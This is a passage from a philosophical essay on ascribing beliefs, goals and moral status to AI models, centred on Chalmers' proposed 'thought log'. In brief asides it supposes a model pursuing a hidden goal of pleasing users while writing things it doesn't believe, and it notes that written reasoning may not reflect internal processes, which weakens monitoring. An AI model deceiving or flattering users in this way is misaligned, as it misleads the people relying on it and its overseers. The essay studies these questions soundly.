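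Some consider instability the most serious difficulty in ascribing goals to a model, because a small change in the wording of a request can make it behave very differently. One reply is that every conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that one hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour, and that the model sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. Testing the second reply requires evidence from inside the model, because almost any behaviour could fit some hidden goal. The first is easier to test. Researchers could reword an instruction halfway through a task, without changing its meaning, and see whether the agent kept to its plan.

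We also need a way to tell what a model believes from what it merely represents. A model that summarises a novel must represent events that never happened. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that belief might require a model to mark some of its representations as true and use that mark in producing its output. Researchers disagree about whether current models do this. The same problem arose for the chess program, because its arrays for the current position and for Q have the same form.

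### A log of an AI system's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to read attitudes such as beliefs and goals directly from AI systems, a project he calls *propositional interpretability*. He argues that researchers need to identify whole propositions, not just active concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. He argues that they also need to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

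He proposes a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. In his short chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A fuller log would also record the system's reasons and the mechanisms involved.

His example contains no rejected moves, but a log for a searching program would consist mostly of them. To record them correctly, it would need entries such as "suppose I play B and the opponent replies". Without the word "suppose", a reader could mistake the entry for a belief about the board or a goal. The mistake would be serious if someone used the log to check whether an agent was safe. An agent may have to represent deleting a customer's files in order to avoid deleting them, and a log that didn't mark this as a supposition would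 make the agent look dangerous.

Chalmers thinks that what normally produces a state and what the system does with it can both help us identify the state's content. We can't yet learn much from existing methods about attitudes such as beliefs and goals. Probes are best at finding belief-like states, and researchers can train a probe only if they already know the truth about what it is meant to detect. Methods that divide activity into features mostly find concepts, such as "rabbit", without showing what the model uses them for. Some features may not even be concepts. A feature that is active when a model flatters someone may reflect a habit of flattery rather than a representation of it.

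A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, which often mention beliefs, goals or intentions, but Chalmers, like others, warns that it may not match what happens inside the model. If an agent follows its written plan, we have more reason to treat the plan as part of the process that produces its actions than as a report on that process.

Chalmers argues that researchers can keep a log of this kind without assuming that AI systems have minds, because they can use *generalized* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, he says, even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has the goal of reaching another one. This makes the project easier to start. But a thermostat doesn't look ahead, so if it has a goal in this sense, we learn almost nothing about whether a system plans by finding a goal in it.

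In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers makes a similar proposal about chatbots, which he describes as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief the way interpretationists define a belief, but offers the definition only to introduce a new term, not as a theory of belief. We can say that Claude quasi-believes animal welfare is important and leave open whether it believes this in the way a person does.

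### Sceptical replies

Some critics think we should avoid everyday words for mental states altogether. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. The warning is reasonable, but it is about how people react to these words and doesn't settle whether the words are ever accurate.

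*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a language model has no beliefs because nothing happens inside it except digital electronics. If this argument worked, it would also show that people have no beliefs, because a complete physical description of a brain wouldn't include beliefs either. The paper also treats a model's statement that it has no awareness as accurate. But that statement can be evidence that the model lacks beliefs only if a statement that it has beliefs would also be evidence.

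DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism leads us to ascribe mental states to too many artificial systems. We could be stricter by ascribing beliefs only to systems that look ahead, using their representations to work out what would follow from their actions. This would exclude the thermostat and the lookup table but still include Shannon's program. Anyone who finds that absurd needs further conditions, such as plans that last or beliefs that change with evidence.

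*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the gap between content and attitude. It considers the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's words have content on Millikan's theory, because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the model has mental states, according to the review. The review also finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people ascribe to them. Its point about content applies to the array for Q too, which can describe a position whether or not the program has a mind.

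A further objection comes from *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, which argues that language models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions to give their words a meaning. Evidence that a model plans a rhyme doesn't answer this objection, because planning what to write is different from meaning something by it, even if people usually do both at once. A model could select "rabbit" in advance and write a line that leads up to it without intending to tell anyone anything.

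### Planning and moral status

Whether a system has goals may also affect whether we can wrong it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that people are harmed when their desires are not satisfied. If so, a system with desires might be harmed too. They add that more may be necessary, such as consciousness. Agency could then give a system moral status, or help to give it, so evidence of planning would be relevant.

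Planning makes it easier to say what a system's goals are and when something has frustrated them. If an agent keeps an objective through many setbacks and finds new ways to reach it, we have better reason to ascribe a desire to it than if it had made only one helpful move. Planning also lets a system act now for the sake of a distant outcome.

But the ability to look ahead doesn't explain why an outcome should matter to the system. If we reverse the sign of every score, the same search will make the program play to lose. Few people would accept that a chess program that lost a thousand games overnight had suffered a thousand harms, yet this would follow if a score were enough for a desire of the morally important kind. Someone who thinks agency is enough for moral status must therefore require more than search, perhaps the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them.

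The intentional stance can't settle the matter by itself. Dennett said that people treat chess computers as intentional systems without considering whether the computers are conscious or are moral agents. A player can predict that the computer will protect its queen without deciding whether it would be wrong to switch the computer off.

Chalmers reports that few people think today's AI systems have rights, because the standard view is that they aren't conscious and don't matter morally for their own sake. He thinks some systems may eventually be both conscious and fully reflective rational agents, which would arguably give them a moral status like ours. Reading their thoughts without permission could then violate their privacy, and we would have to weigh this against the protection a thought log might give people.
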